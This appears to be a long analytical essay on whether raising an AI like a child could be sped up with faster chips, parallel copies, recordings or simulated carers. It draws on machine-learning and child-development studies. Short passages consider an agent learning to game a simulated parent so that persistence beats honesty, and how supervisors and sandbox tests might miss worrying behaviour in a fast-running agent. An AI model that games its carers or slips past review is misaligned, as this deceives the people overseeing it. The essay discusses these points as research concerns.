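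If the formula applied to a childhood and the minimum experience were twenty years, getting within 10% of the minimum number of steps would take 220 years of experience, divided among the copies. At the earlier estimates, adult company for fourteen hours a day at $25 an hour would cost about $28 million, and computing would cost up to about $50 million. A large AI company could afford both, but spending more wouldn't reduce the minimum number of steps. If an agent needed at least 5,000 steps, and each had to wait for an hour's conversation, the live part of its childhood would take at least 208 days, however many copies there were.

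### How many copies can current methods use?

McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes ranging from 20 images, for a network that learned to compress pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million observations, for the video game *Dota 2*. Harder tasks tend to have larger critical batch sizes because their examples have less in common. This favours Cannell, since growing up among people is harder than any task the researchers measured. A participant in the discussion with Byrnes argued that an AGI in training could therefore use about as much parallel hardware as anyone had. The participant also cited an image classifier that needed 3,000 steps when each step used the whole dataset, compared with 117,000 with small batches.

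The limit is much lower at the start of training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it by continuing the training of two language models from many saved points, using different batch sizes. The limit began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or almost 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. When the team retrained the smaller model and doubled the batch size as the limit rose, training took 43% fewer steps and produced a slightly better model. A developer could likewise raise an agent by starting with one copy or a few and adding more as it grew.

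Merrill and colleagues also found that the gradient noise scale underestimated the limit by several orders of magnitude, whereas in 2018 it had been accurate to within about one order of magnitude. Anyone who relies on it to predict how many copies a new kind of agent could use might be very wrong.

Reinforcement learning is a closer comparison than reading text, because the model has to produce its own experience. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a language model on mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem. Going from 64 to 1,024 problems per step barely changed how much the model learned from each attempt, so it needed about a sixteenth as many steps. At 2,048 problems, the model began to learn less from each attempt. Because the team didn't add chips for the larger batches, the best saving in actual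 time was 29%. A developer with more chips and more carers could save more, but only up to the same limit on batch size.

How strongly the model reacts to each experience also affects how many copies are useful. *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) found that a tenfold increase in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, lowered the critical batch from about 9,000 responses to 2,000. If the pattern carries over, a child-like learner, which is supposed to learn a lot from each experience, could make use of fewer copies. In the same experiments, training without a limit on how far each update could go collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 responses whatever the batch size, so larger batches collapsed in fewer steps.

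Simulated worlds allow far more copies. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, trained an agent on randomly generated physics puzzles. With the usual set-up, the agent stopped improving after less than ten billion moves. With more than a million puzzles running at once on 128 GPUs, it kept improving up to a trillion moves. But a trillion moves is still about a million in each parallel world, and they note that adding parallel worlds generally saves time but requires more experience. They tested only tasks with frequent rewards. Many things people hope an agent will learn from its upbringing, such as keeping a promise when breaking it would go unnoticed, don't bring quick rewards.

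The copies also need different experiences. In *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) found that adding simulated robots stopped saving much time when they all started their task at the same moment, because they were all at the same stage of it. With staggered starts, training time kept falling beyond 6,000 robots. A hundred copies of an AI raised like a child would likewise lose much of their benefit if they all had the same lessons at the same time.

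### Why a childhood may be different

These limits depend on the learning algorithm. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer method for turning a batch into an update, works well at much larger batch sizes than AdamW, the usual method. A brain-like algorithm might do better than either, or might not learn in batches at all.

The formula also assumes that the examples in a batch are independent samples from the same source. But a child's experiences depend on earlier ones, and their source changes over time. If an agent insults a carer in the morning, its afternoon will be different as a result, and once an agent has learned to talk, everyone it meets responds to it differently.

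Then there is the small amount of data. At almost 17 million tokens a step, the 100 million words a child hears in thirteen years would run out after about six steps. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives a formula that adjusts the batch to the amount of text available. It also fixes a flaw in the 2018 formula, which implies that a batch of one is always the best use of data, contrary to what happens with AdamW. For a training text of *D* tokens, the best batch is

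M = 0.667 × D^0.566

If each word counts as one token, training on 100 million words would take about 4,400 steps, each with a batch of about 22,500 tokens, roughly what a child hears in a day. A hundred copies could split a fourteen-hour day and listen at the same time, for a little over eight minutes each. At that rate, they would get through thirteen years of language in 26 days.

This is encouraging for Cannell, but the formula came from far larger training runs, and those runs involved predicting text. Eight minutes is long enough for a child to hear some new words, but often too short to make a friend or find out that a lie has consequences.

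### Putting the copies back together

In Beukman's experiment, one set of weights controlled the agent in all million worlds, and every update drew on experience from all of them, so there was nothing to merge. But Byrnes's ten copies would each change during their conversation, and the developer would have to reconcile ten sets of weights.

Averaging the copies' weights can work surprisingly well. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google tried it in their 2017 paper on federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send back only the changes. They trained two copies of a small network on different sets of handwritten digits and averaged the results. The average did better on the full set of digits than either copy when the two had started with identical weights, but much worse when they had started with different weights. Byrnes's copies would start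 out identical, which is the favourable case. But the Google team found that training could stall or break down if the copies worked alone for too long between averages, so merging every hour is probably safer than merging every year.

Cannell suggests sharing memories instead, which avoids averaging weights that have drifted apart. Brains record experiences during the day and replay them during sleep. His agents would do the same with the experiences of all their copies, and the replays might seem to them like dreams. The agent would still have to learn from memories of choices it might not have made, and whether it would remain one agent with one set of values is a separate problem.

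Robots have shared experience this way for a decade. In 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google reported training a single network on over 800,000 attempts to pick up objects, which between 6 and 14 robot arms had made in two months. One arm would have needed one to two and a half years to make as many. Grasping suits this approach because each attempt takes seconds and hardly depends on the one before.

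Some commercial software already learns from huge numbers of people at once. In September 2025, the company that makes Cursor, a coding tool, described how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, and the company used people's decisions to accept or reject its suggestions as rewards. Releasing each new version and collecting enough responses for the next one took one and a half to two hours. So even a company with this much live human feedback has to wait between updates. At two hours each, the 4,400 steps in the language example would take about a year.

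Pressing a key to accept a line of code involves very little contact with another person. Cursor's users give many such brief reactions without ever knowing the model, whereas a carer is supposed to get to know it over a long time. So far, merging has worked best on short, separate tasks with a clear measure of success.

### Cannell's "hivemind"

Memory limits how different the copies can be. Cannell estimates that a brain-sized model needs about 10 terabytes for its weights, even at only about one bit per connection, and that each copy needs another 10 to 100 gigabytes for whatever it is currently doing. A thousand GPUs with 80 gigabytes each have 80 terabytes in total, which is enough for a hundred copies that share their weights (at most 20 terabytes) but not for a hundred with their own (about 1,000 terabytes). Cannell therefore expects a cluster of a thousand GPUs to run 100 to 1,000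 agents at real-time speed or better only if they share most of their skills, concepts and memories.

He warns that too much sharing produces a "hivemind" that explores too few of the possible ways to think. Copies that share nearly everything will tend to make the same mistakes and try the same things, so their experience is less varied and less useful to merge. A fault in one copy would probably be present in all of them. He would also put the copies in separate simulated worlds, because a village would be very strange if it had a hundred near-identical children who all knew what any one of them had just learned.

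If each copy had its own weights, the copies could vary more, but a hundred of them would take up about 12,500 GPUs. They would also become harder to merge as they diverged.

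## Does social learning need a live carer?

An agent that needs 20,000 hours of live interaction takes at least 2.3 years to raise, however fast its chips are. If it could get nine-tenths of those hours from recordings played at a thousand times normal speed, and everything except the remaining live interaction ran that fast too, the upbringing would take about three months. Byrnes thinks something like this may be possible, because he believes children learn most of what they know about social life by watching people. Experiments with young children partly support this, but infants and toddlers often learn less from a recording than from someone in the room.

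### Learning by watching

Byrnes doesn't expect an upbringing to work without any interaction, but he suspects that interaction could be a small addition to a childhood spent mostly watching. A child who is watching can still choose what to look at, guess what people will do next, and later practise what it has seen.

Byrnes cites David Lancy's *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which concludes that adults in most cultures rarely teach children directly, and that children pick up survival skills in other ways. When adults do teach directly, they are usually trying to manage the child's behaviour. Byrnes thinks people in educated Western countries overrate lessons and feedback because their culture relies on them so heavily.

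Lancy's evidence shows that children can learn a lot without lessons, but lessons are only one kind of interaction. A girl whom nobody teaches to fish still has parents who feed and comfort her, and a brother who hits back. Lancy also makes an exception for managing behaviour, which is closer to what an AI's carers would be trying to do than teaching a skill like fishing. Byrnes thinks this management has little to do with how parents want their children to behave as adults. That is plausible for telling a child to be quiet, but less so for telling her not to hurt her brother.

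Byrnes suggests saving time by letting the agent watch YouTube videos at high speed. People could label the videos beforehand, including which characters deserve admiration. He thinks people tend to copy those they admire, partly because of an innate drive to feel liked and admired. Parents can only hope that their child looks up to them and not to a classmate who starts fights, but a developer might be able to adjust the agent's feelings about particular people directly. Byrnes doesn't know whether any of this would work.

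### Mandarin from a person and from a television

Young infants can tell apart the speech sounds of every language, but between six and twelve months they get much worse at hearing differences that their own language doesn't use. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether a little foreign speech could reverse this decline, and whether the speech had to come from a live person.

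Nine-month-old American infants attended twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. In each session, a Mandarin speaker read from children's books and played with toys, often making eye contact and using the infants' names. A control group had the same kind of sessions in English. Afterwards, the infants heard a repeating Mandarin syllable that sometimes changed to a similar one. If they turned their heads when the syllable changed, they were shown a mechanical toy as a reward.

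The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%; guessing would give 50%. After five hours, the Mandarin group did about as well as infants who had grown up hearing the language in Taiwan.

In a second experiment, other infants watched or only listened to professional recordings of the same speakers presenting the same material. They did no better than the English group, even though they heard about 50% more Mandarin syllables than the infants with live speakers.

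The result is striking, but the groups were small. Only 10 of the 16 infants who started the live Mandarin sessions finished both the sessions and the test, compared with 28 of the 32 who got recordings. If the more restless infants dropped out of the live group, its average would be misleadingly high.

The infants also paid less attention to the recordings. On a five-point scale, observers rated their attention at 3.5 with a live speaker, 2.8 with video and 1.5 with sound alone. A developer may find it easier to hold an AI's attention than a baby's. Kuhl and colleagues also cite experiments in which young songbirds learned songs from recordings that they could play by pressing a key. Those birds, at least, seem able to learn without a live tutor if they have some control over a recording.

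Human infants sometimes learn from recordings too. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes a study in which infants regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after watching videos daily for three weeks. In another study, one-year-olds regained their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home while their parents went about their usual routines.

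### How much worse is video?

The video deficit is the difference between what children learn from video and what they learn face to face. Strouse and Samson's *Learning from video* (2021) combined 122 comparisons from 59 reports on children up to age six. The dataset covers 3,004 participants, according to the Language and Cognition Lab's *Video deficit*.

The measured deficit averaged about half a standard deviation, a unit based on how much children's scores usually vary. Education Week (2020) translates this into percentiles. If children who learned from video scored at the 50th percentile, those who learned in person would score at the 69th.

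| Comparisons | Average deficit | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53 | 0.41 to 0.66 |
| Children under three | 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.77 |
| Children of three and over | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.50 |
| Finding a hidden object | 1.00 | 0.60 to 1.40 |
| Imitating an action | 0.58 | 0.41 to 0.76 |
| Learning language | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.41 |

Strouse and Samson warn that the true deficit may be smaller, because some of the studies may be of poor quality and researchers may have been less likely to publish results that showed no deficit.

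For an AI, a deficit of this size might hardly matter. If an hour of video taught the agent only a tenth as much as an hour with a person, the developer could show it ten times as much video. If it watched at a thousand times real speed, it would still learn a hundred times faster than from a person. Relying on video is a serious problem only if some things can't be learned from it. The Mandarin experiment suggests this may be true for infants, since extra syllables didn't help them, but five hours is too short to tell slow learning from none.

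The effect of age is also encouraging. Suppose an agent needed three hours of live interaction a day only for the equivalent of its first three years, and could learn from recordings after that. It would need about 3,300 live hours instead of 20,000, which would take a little under eight months with carers working fourteen hours a day. But this is a big extrapolation from tests of words and hidden toys. A ten-year-old can learn geography from television, but is less likely to learn how to make up with a friend that way.

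### Presence or response?

Unlike a recording, a live carer is physically present and responds contingently, meaning that the timing and content of each response depend on what the child has just done. A program can respond this way but cannot be physically present, so it matters a lot to a developer whether presence or contingent response helps children learn.

Video chat lets researchers test responsiveness separately from physical presence. In *Skype me! Socially Contingent Interactions Help Toddlers Learn Language*, Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2013) taught made-up verbs to 36 two-year-olds. One group was taught by a person in the room and another over video chat. The third watched a recording of a video chat with a different child, so the speaker smiled and paused at the wrong moments for them.

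Toddlers learned new verbs in person and over video chat but not from a recording, according to SRCD's *Responsive Interactions Key to Toddlers' Ability to Learn Language* (2013). *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* gives the example of "meeping", a made-up word for a turning action. To test the toddlers, a voice asked them to find which of two clips, shown side by side, showed meeping. With only twelve toddlers in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between video chat and a person in the room.

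A larger experiment gave a less hopeful result. In *Let's Chat* (2018), Troseth and colleagues tested 176 toddlers, aged about 24 or 30 months. A woman looked into a bucket and said she could see a "modi", while another unfamiliar object was in plain view. The toddler had to work out from her gaze that the word meant the hidden object. The experiment separately varied whether she was in the room or on a screen, and whether she responded to the child or kept to a script. In the responsive versions, she used the child's name and waited when the child got distracted.

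Toddlers of both ages learned the word from a woman in the room who responded to them. The older ones also learned it when she was in the room but ignored what they did. Neither age group reliably learned it when she was on a screen, even when she responded to them.

Troseth and colleagues suggest that the screen itself may have been the difficulty. Their toddlers saw flat images and then had to choose between solid objects, whereas Roseberry's were tested on a screen. Almost all of Troseth's toddlers watched television every week, and none were used to video chat, so they may have learned that people on screens aren't talking to them. In an earlier study by Troseth's group, two-year-olds first spent five minutes chatting and playing games with a woman on live video. They then used what she told them to find a hidden toy about as well as children who heard it from someone in the room.

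An AI that grew up in a simulated world might not have this difficulty, because its carer and its toys would be in the same world. The difficulty could reappear when the AI moved to a real house and had to apply its simulated carer's lessons to real people.

Strouse and Samson found no reliable difference between live and recorded video overall, but this is weak evidence against contingent response, because in ten of their fifteen live-video comparisons the adult couldn't see the child and so couldn't respond. The other five were all about language, and their simple average deficit is 0.22, compared with 0.32 across 16 comparisons of language learning from recordings. Contingent response may therefore help a little, but the difference is too small and the studies too few to be sure.

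A live carer may also matter less as children get older. *Let's Chat* notes that toddlers learn words well from conversations they only overhear, including on video, which fits Byrnes's view. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* reports that pseudo-contingent video worked as well as a live reader for preschoolers listening to a story. This kind of video is a recording that imitates a conversation, for example by asking a question and pausing for an answer.

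These experiments tested sounds, words, imitation and simple problems, usually after brief exposure. None measured whether children became kinder or more honest, so a child could learn the word "modi" from a television and still need a real person to learn why people keep promises.

Studies of deprivation come closer to measuring social development. The AI Horizons Institute's *Neuro- and Developmental- Inspired AI White Paper* cites research on monkeys raised in isolation, which could not interact with other monkeys and injured their own young. It also cites a study of orphans who suffered severe early deprivation. As adults, they had social difficulties much more often than other people, even though they had been adopted. These cases show that growing up without company can do lasting harm. But the children lacked nearly everything a family provides, so we can't infer from their difficulties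 whether a responsive simulation would have been enough.

### A virtual infant and its carer

A scripted carer is the easiest kind to speed up. In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) put a virtual infant with two jointed arms in a room with two balls and a simple carer. The infant's rewards came from some form of curiosity, such as a preference for novelty or for situations whose outcome it was uncertain about, and it received none for being sociable.

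The carer watched the infant and waited for it to point. If the infant pointed at the carer, they played hide and seek. If it pointed at the pink ball, the carer rolled the ball to it, and if it pointed at the green one, the carer threw it around the room. Infants rewarded for novelty or uncertainty started one of these games in about 90% of episodes, compared with 39% for an infant that moved at random.

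In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues varied how often the carer responded, from 1% of episodes to 99%. Each infant's simulation ran for 10 million steps, or about twelve days of simulated time. Infants with responsive carers became much better than those with unresponsive carers at predicting what the carer and the balls would do in lively situations, and only slightly worse in quiet ones.

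This shows that a very simple program can improve an agent's learning by responding to what the agent does. But the unresponsive carer only stood and watched, so its infants also saw far less happen. A fairer test would include a carer that threw balls as often as the responsive one but ignored the infant, like the out-of-step recordings in Roseberry's study.

The infants were also learning to predict their carer, which is different from learning to care about it. They sought it out because it made interesting things happen. One infant rewarded for surprise spent most of its ball game knocking the ball between its own arms. An agent with social drives might benefit more from the carer's company, but it might also need a much more convincing carer.

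### Language models as parents

A language model could respond to far more than pointing. In 2025, the AI Horizons Institute at the University of Rochester proposed using existing language models as "surrogate parents" for a new kind of model. During a waking phase, the parent would show the young model pictures and other material and discuss what it was shown. The young model would store these experiences, then build them into its general knowledge during a sleep phase. Once it could communicate, it would start learning directly from people.

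Using a language model as the carer would remove most of the live hours. People speak at roughly two and a half words a second, so a model that produced 100 words a second could hold a conversation at 40 times normal speed. The simulated carer's face and gestures would be harder to speed up, since the best generated video runs at about real time.

The proposal is only a plan. According to the white paper, current language models invent facts, lack social awareness and only get their values at the end of training. A young model could pick up these faults from a parent model. Tang and Yen's students, for instance, became more cautious or more reckless depending on which model had written their science answers. Early results for teaching aren't very encouraging either, since BabyLM's interactive entries generally scored lower than models that only read.

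A developer would also want to know how closely a simulated parent behaves like a human one. Most tests of whether language models can stand in for people use surveys and short experiments. In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University built language-model "digital twins" of members of an American survey panel, using detailed information about each person. Across 19 studies, the twins matched the real people's answers with about 75% accuracy, but models given only each person's basic demographics were just as accurate. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only about 0.2.

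A simulated parent wouldn't have to copy any particular person, so it could fail a test like this and still be a good parent. In other ways its job would be harder than answering a survey, because it would have to stay consistent for years, remember what happened last week, and notice when a child is lying. A model that gives believable answers to strangers might still forgive everything a child does, or forget a rule the day after setting it.

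The agent would also have thousands of hours to find its simulated parent's weaknesses. Human children do this too, but a human parent usually notices eventually and changes tactics. If the simulated parent always gave in after the third request, the agent could learn that persistence works better than honesty, and carry that lesson into its dealings with people. Real carers could review some of the conversations and correct the parent, but reviewing them all at human speed would use up the time the simulation had saved.

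Researchers could already run a small version of the comparison. They could give identical young agents a few hundred hours with a live person, a language model or a recording made with another agent, and then see how each agent treats someone it has never met. That would take only two or three weeks if people worked in shifts.

The order in which simulated and human carers are introduced is also worth testing. The Rochester plan starts with simulated parents and brings in people later, once the model can talk to them. But the video deficit, children's tendency to learn less from video than from a live person, is largest before age three. If an AI develops like a child, the human carers should come first.

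## Would a faster or copied upbringing still give the claimed benefits?

The bluntest denial that a faster upbringing would give the same benefits comes from science fiction. Chiang (2010), in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, follows Ana, a former zookeeper who spends years raising "digients", digital creatures that learn from experience. A company that wants superhuman AI turns down her digients, partly because raising them takes so long. Ana concludes that the common sense people gain from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to produce, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". If she is right, developers can save time only by giving up some of the benefits of an upbringing.

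### What "incompressible" rules out

Ana's phrase comes from information theory. The complexity of a string of digits *x*, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string itself can do the job:

K(x) ≥ |x| − c

where |x| is the length of the string and *c* is a small constant. The results of a thousand coin tosses are almost certainly incompressible, while a thousand sevens in a row are not. Time doesn't appear in the formula. A fast computer prints an incompressible string sooner than a slow one, and it doesn't skip a digit.

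If experience is incompressible in this sense, a developer can't replace twenty years of it with a summary, but can still run an agent through all of it faster. Computer scientists also use a measure called logical depth, which is high when a short program needs a very large number of steps to produce its result. Adult judgement may have high logical depth, in which case nobody could skip the steps, but faster chips would still complete each one in less time.

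In principle, speeding up a sealed simulation doesn't change how an agent develops. If a program generates everything the agent sees and hears, running both a thousand times faster gives the agent the same experiences in the same order. Speed can change how the agent develops only through its contact with the outside world, which includes the people who talk to it, the physical objects it handles and the supervisors who decide when to step in.

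The novella treats speed similarly. The company that makes the digients runs newborn ones in a "hothouse", where they get through a few months of learning to see and move in about a week. It slows them to real time when they are ready for language and social life, because human trainers then take over. Ana later tells the company she is courting that a large enough population of digients wouldn't need people any more, so a whole society of them could run at hothouse speed. She has doubts about whether this would produce the geniuses she is promising.

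To rule out a faster upbringing, Ana would have to add that much of the necessary experience comes from live people or physical objects, and that no simulation can replace them. To rule out parallel copies too, she would have to add that these experiences must happen one after another. Even then, the upbringing would only have to last as long as the agent needs with the outside world. If it needed 5,000 hours, that would be about 208 days. The upbringing would have to last twenty years only if the agent needed the outside world for nearly all of that time.

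Taken literally, the claim is also too strong. Byrnes estimates that an adult mind stores about 10 GB in total, and twenty years of video at one megabit a second would take up about 8,000 times as much. Most of what a person sees leaves little stored in the mind. Ana could reply that nobody knows in advance which experiences will matter.

Stinson, in *Raising an AI Teenager*, quotes Ana with approval, argues that an AI has to act physically and socially to understand the world, and sees little reason to think that bigger datasets or faster processors alone will lead to AGI. AI has since solved famous mathematical problems without a childhood, so some difficult work clearly doesn't require the kind of experience a person has. But pretrained models borrowed experience by learning from text by people who had lived through what they wrote about, so their success doesn't prove that anyone can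 compress experience.

### Twenty-five years of eyesight in one training run

Better evidence against Ana comes from computer vision. Newborns see blurry images with little contrast or colour, and their sight improves over many years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, combined decades of measurements into a timetable of how sight develops from birth to age 25. They then filtered a network's training images to match, starting with a newborn's view and ending with an adult's. In their main version, each pass through the images stood for two months of life, so the 25 years took 150 passes.

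Researchers tested image-recognition networks on pictures that gave conflicting clues, such as an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin. Adults go by the shape about 96% of the time. A network trained in the usual way on 1.5 million images did so 34% of the time. One trained on the developmental timetable did so 83% of the time, but was 4.3 percentage points less accurate than the usual network at ordinary recognition. A network trained on a milder version of the timetable went by shape 70% of the time and was slightly more accurate than the usual network.

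When Lu and colleagues applied the same filters in shuffled order, the network relied less on shape. This suggests that the network trained in the original order got a benefit of human development from the sequence of stages, without 25 years of seeing. The result is a fairly clear counterexample to the idea that development has no shortcuts, although it concerns only eyesight.

The experiment also shows how someone copying childhood by guesswork could miss most of the benefit. Earlier researchers had concentrated on blur, the most obvious feature of infant vision, but imitating only the development of sharpness raised reliance on shape from 34% to 41%. Imitating only the development of contrast raised it to 73%.

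### Chicks and their digital twins

Researchers have compared real and simulated upbringings most directly with newborn chicks, which can walk on their first day and need no parent. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) builds on an experiment in which chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone between two screens. For a week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual shape rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on, or become attached to, something they see early in life. In the second week, the experimenters used the screens to test whether the chick preferred its object to a blank screen, and whether it could tell its object, shown from a new angle, from an unfamiliar one shown at the same time.

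Pak and colleagues then built a digital twin, a virtual replica of the chamber, and raised 312 machines in it. Each had a simple virtual body, a camera and a small neural network, and was rewarded only for novelty. After a million moves, the team froze each network's weights to imitate the point at which chicks stop learning about their object, then gave the machines the same tests.

Every chick imprinted, but only 37% of the machines did. From new angles, 87% of the chicks recognised their object, compared with 5% of the machines. Another 21% of the machines preferred the wrong object, which often looked more like the view they were raised with. The machines also differed from one another far more than the chicks did.

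The virtual chamber may not explain why Pak's machines failed. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) moved a camera around similar chambers and collected 10,000 images for each way of raising the chicks. Larger networks trained on these images learned to recognise the object from new angles. So the simulated views contained enough information, but Pak's machines did not use it.

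But Pandey and colleagues also set an easier test. They trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the network's output, whereas a chick has to recognise its object and walk over to it. Their camera also didn't follow any particular chick's path, and its images never showed a wing or a foot.

*Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) tested which parts of the experience mattered. Networks learned from 80,000 images of a virtual room with one object in it. All but the smallest began to group new objects by shape, whereas untrained networks grouped them by colour. The networks failed to group by shape when the researchers shuffled the images, and mostly fell short when the camera didn't turn or jumped from place to place.

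Some of this result follows from the learning method, which treats images close together in time as belonging together. Shuffling the images destroys that signal. The result is therefore evidence that continuity from one moment to the next helps, but it provides little evidence about continuity over years. Parallel copies could each have continuous experiences, as long as the developer didn't break them up.

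The design of the networks' eyes also affected what they learned. In another experiment, Pandey and colleagues passed video from people's head-mounted cameras through artificial retinas. Networks learned to group objects by shape if the retina registered colour only in a small central area, roughly as human eyes do. With larger colour areas, they kept grouping them by colour. Few designers of a simulated body would have expected the size of the colour area to have this effect.

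Other researchers have suggested that newborns need a slow visual world, because young chicks reportedly preferred slowly turning objects. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, could not reproduce that preference. When the objects were like the original ones, the chicks strongly preferred the faster one. A speeded-up childhood would probably be safe either way, because if the agent and its world run at the same multiple of real time, the agent sees objects turn at normal speed. The danger would be showing speeded-up video to an agent whose thinking isn't speeded up to match.

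### Missing the window

Some experiences have to come early. A child whose cataract is removed too late may never see well with that eye, even if the surgery succeeds. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) reports similar critical periods in ordinary neural networks. Biologists usually attribute these periods to chemical changes in the brain, but neural networks have no chemistry, so a developer might not avoid critical periods by leaving those changes out of an artificial brain.

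Researchers trained a network to classify small pictures, but blurred the pictures at the start to imitate a cataract. However long the blur lasted, the network then made 160 passes through clear pictures. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate was up to three times as high as it would have been without the blur. A blur of 40 passes did the most harm when it began around pass 30, and little or none when it began much later.

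*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds the same effect in much simpler networks and attributes it to the depth of the network and the structure of its data. An agent with a deep network could therefore have critical periods that nobody designed.

The window in these networks depends on how much training they have had, not on how much time has passed. An agent on a faster chip still goes through the window, but its carers can easily miss it. At a thousand times real speed, the first two years of experience pass in 17.5 hours. A hundred copies running at real speed and sharing their weights would collect two years of experience in about a week. If the agent resembled the infants who learned Mandarin sounds only from a live speaker, its developer would have to bring in people almost immediately and slow the agent down while they were there.

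Missing the critical learning period may be less serious than it first appeared. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment and found that resetting the learning rate to its high starting value almost closed the gap. When the poor start was training on only 1,000 clear pictures, the reset closed the gap completely.

This remedy would have a drawback for a raised agent. A high learning rate changes more of what the network has already learned, so a developer who used one to repair an agent's eyesight might also weaken its early moral habits. Pawlak also blurred only some categories of picture during early training. The network later confused those categories with others, which is hard to notice when overall accuracy is high. By analogy, an agent whose simulated childhood gave it a distorted view of old people, for example,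 might behave well enough with everyone else to pass most tests.

Critical periods may not apply to values. Achille and colleagues found that networks recovered quickly if the early pictures were upside down or had systematically wrong labels. Those changes affect how the network uses the pictures but leave their fine detail intact. If values are more like labels than like eyesight, a developer could correct them late, but anyone else who influenced the agent later could change them too.

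### Whom the agent would care about

Social bonds are harder to speed up than eyesight because they involve people, who live in real time. Suppose the agent spends one hour of each of its days with a live carer and the other 23 hours at a thousand times real speed. Each of its days then takes about 61 minutes, and twenty years of them take 311 days. Carers would have to work in shifts day and night. A carer on an eight-hour shift would see the agent on about eight of its days in a row, then not again for at least two of its weeks.

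The agent might tolerate that, since many children love a parent who works away from home. But the carer would have known the agent for less than a year by the time it grew up, and would have seen it change from a toddler to a schoolchild in a few months. No one knows whether people would become attached to such an agent, or whether it would notice if they didn't.

If carers spent only one hour with the agent each real day and it ran at full speed the rest of the time, about 2.6 years would pass for the agent between conversations.

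It would have to spend that time with someone, and an experiment with artificial fish suggests why this matters. Real zebrafish come to prefer fish with the markings they grew up among, whatever their own markings are. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) raised eight artificial fish in virtual tanks, four orange fish in one group and four blue fish in another, and rewarded them only for curiosity. In tests, the fish spent an average of 85.9% of their time near fish of the colour they had grown up with, and when all eight shared a tank they separated by colour.

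So a simulated upbringing can produce something like a social preference, even without social drives. But preferring company is very different from caring about it, and the strength of the preference varied a lot between fish. Five spent more than 90% of their time with their own colour, while the other three spent only 55% to 63%.

The fish also preferred whichever companions had been present as they grew up. An agent that has 5,000 hours with people in a twenty-year childhood spends less than 3% of that time with them. The rest of its company might be simulated characters or copies of itself. If it develops as the fish did, it could grow up sociable and still prefer those companions to us. An advocate could reply that the simulated characters would look and talk like people. That resemblance might extend the preference to real people, although the agent would eventually discover that they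 are slower and less convenient than the simulated ones.

### Supervising a childhood that never waits

Gradual growth under supervision doesn't seem to require an AI to be much like a human, but it does require supervisors who can keep up. If a supervisor goes home for sixteen hours, an agent running at a thousand times real speed will age 1.8 years overnight, and about seven years between Friday evening and Monday morning. At five times real speed, it will age a little over three days overnight, a gap most parents could manage.

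Recording everything doesn't solve the problem. Reviewing a random 1% of a twenty-year childhood would take people about 1,750 hours. If the agent briefly did something worrying ten times, reviewers would have about a 90% chance of missing every instance. It would have to happen about 300 times for them to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Software can search the rest. In Chiang's novella, a digient repeats a swear word it picked up from a trainer. The company resets all its digients to a copy from three days earlier and starts searching every session for bad language. The reset also erases their discovery that rolling down a hill is fun. A real developer could do the same, but a program can find swear words much more reliably than early signs of contempt.

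Pausing would be more useful. If reviewers worked in shifts and stopped the agent for an hour after each week of its life, they would add only 43 days to a twenty-year childhood. An hour a week is less supervision than most children get, although reviewers could look directly at the agent's records and perhaps at its thoughts.

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell proposes that human judges inspect the thoughts and memories of agents in a simulated world, score how well each agent serves the interests of others, and train narrow AI systems to predict the scores. In the most ambitious test, the winning agent gains great power over its world. It can then give up its own life to bring everyone else back, or keep its power and leave them dead. This test would help with one of the worst problems of a slow upbringing, which is that nobody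 can see in advance how a child will behave once it has power over people.

The test works only if the agent believes its world is real, which is one reason Cannell wants a closed simulation. The judges therefore couldn't tell the agent that it had done something wrong, so the agents would have to learn decency from each other. Cannell also expects scores to fluctuate early on, because altruistic adults may once have been selfish children. That would make it hard to tell whether a low score came from a bad design or from a phase the agent would outgrow. Byrnes expects sandbox tests and inspection of an AI's inner workings to provide some further evidence, but doubts that they would be enough.

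### One life or a hundred

Copying an adult digient preserves its history. Ana reflects that every copy would still have lived a lifetime, and would remember learning "how it felt to tell a lie". The copies' histories would differ only after the copying.

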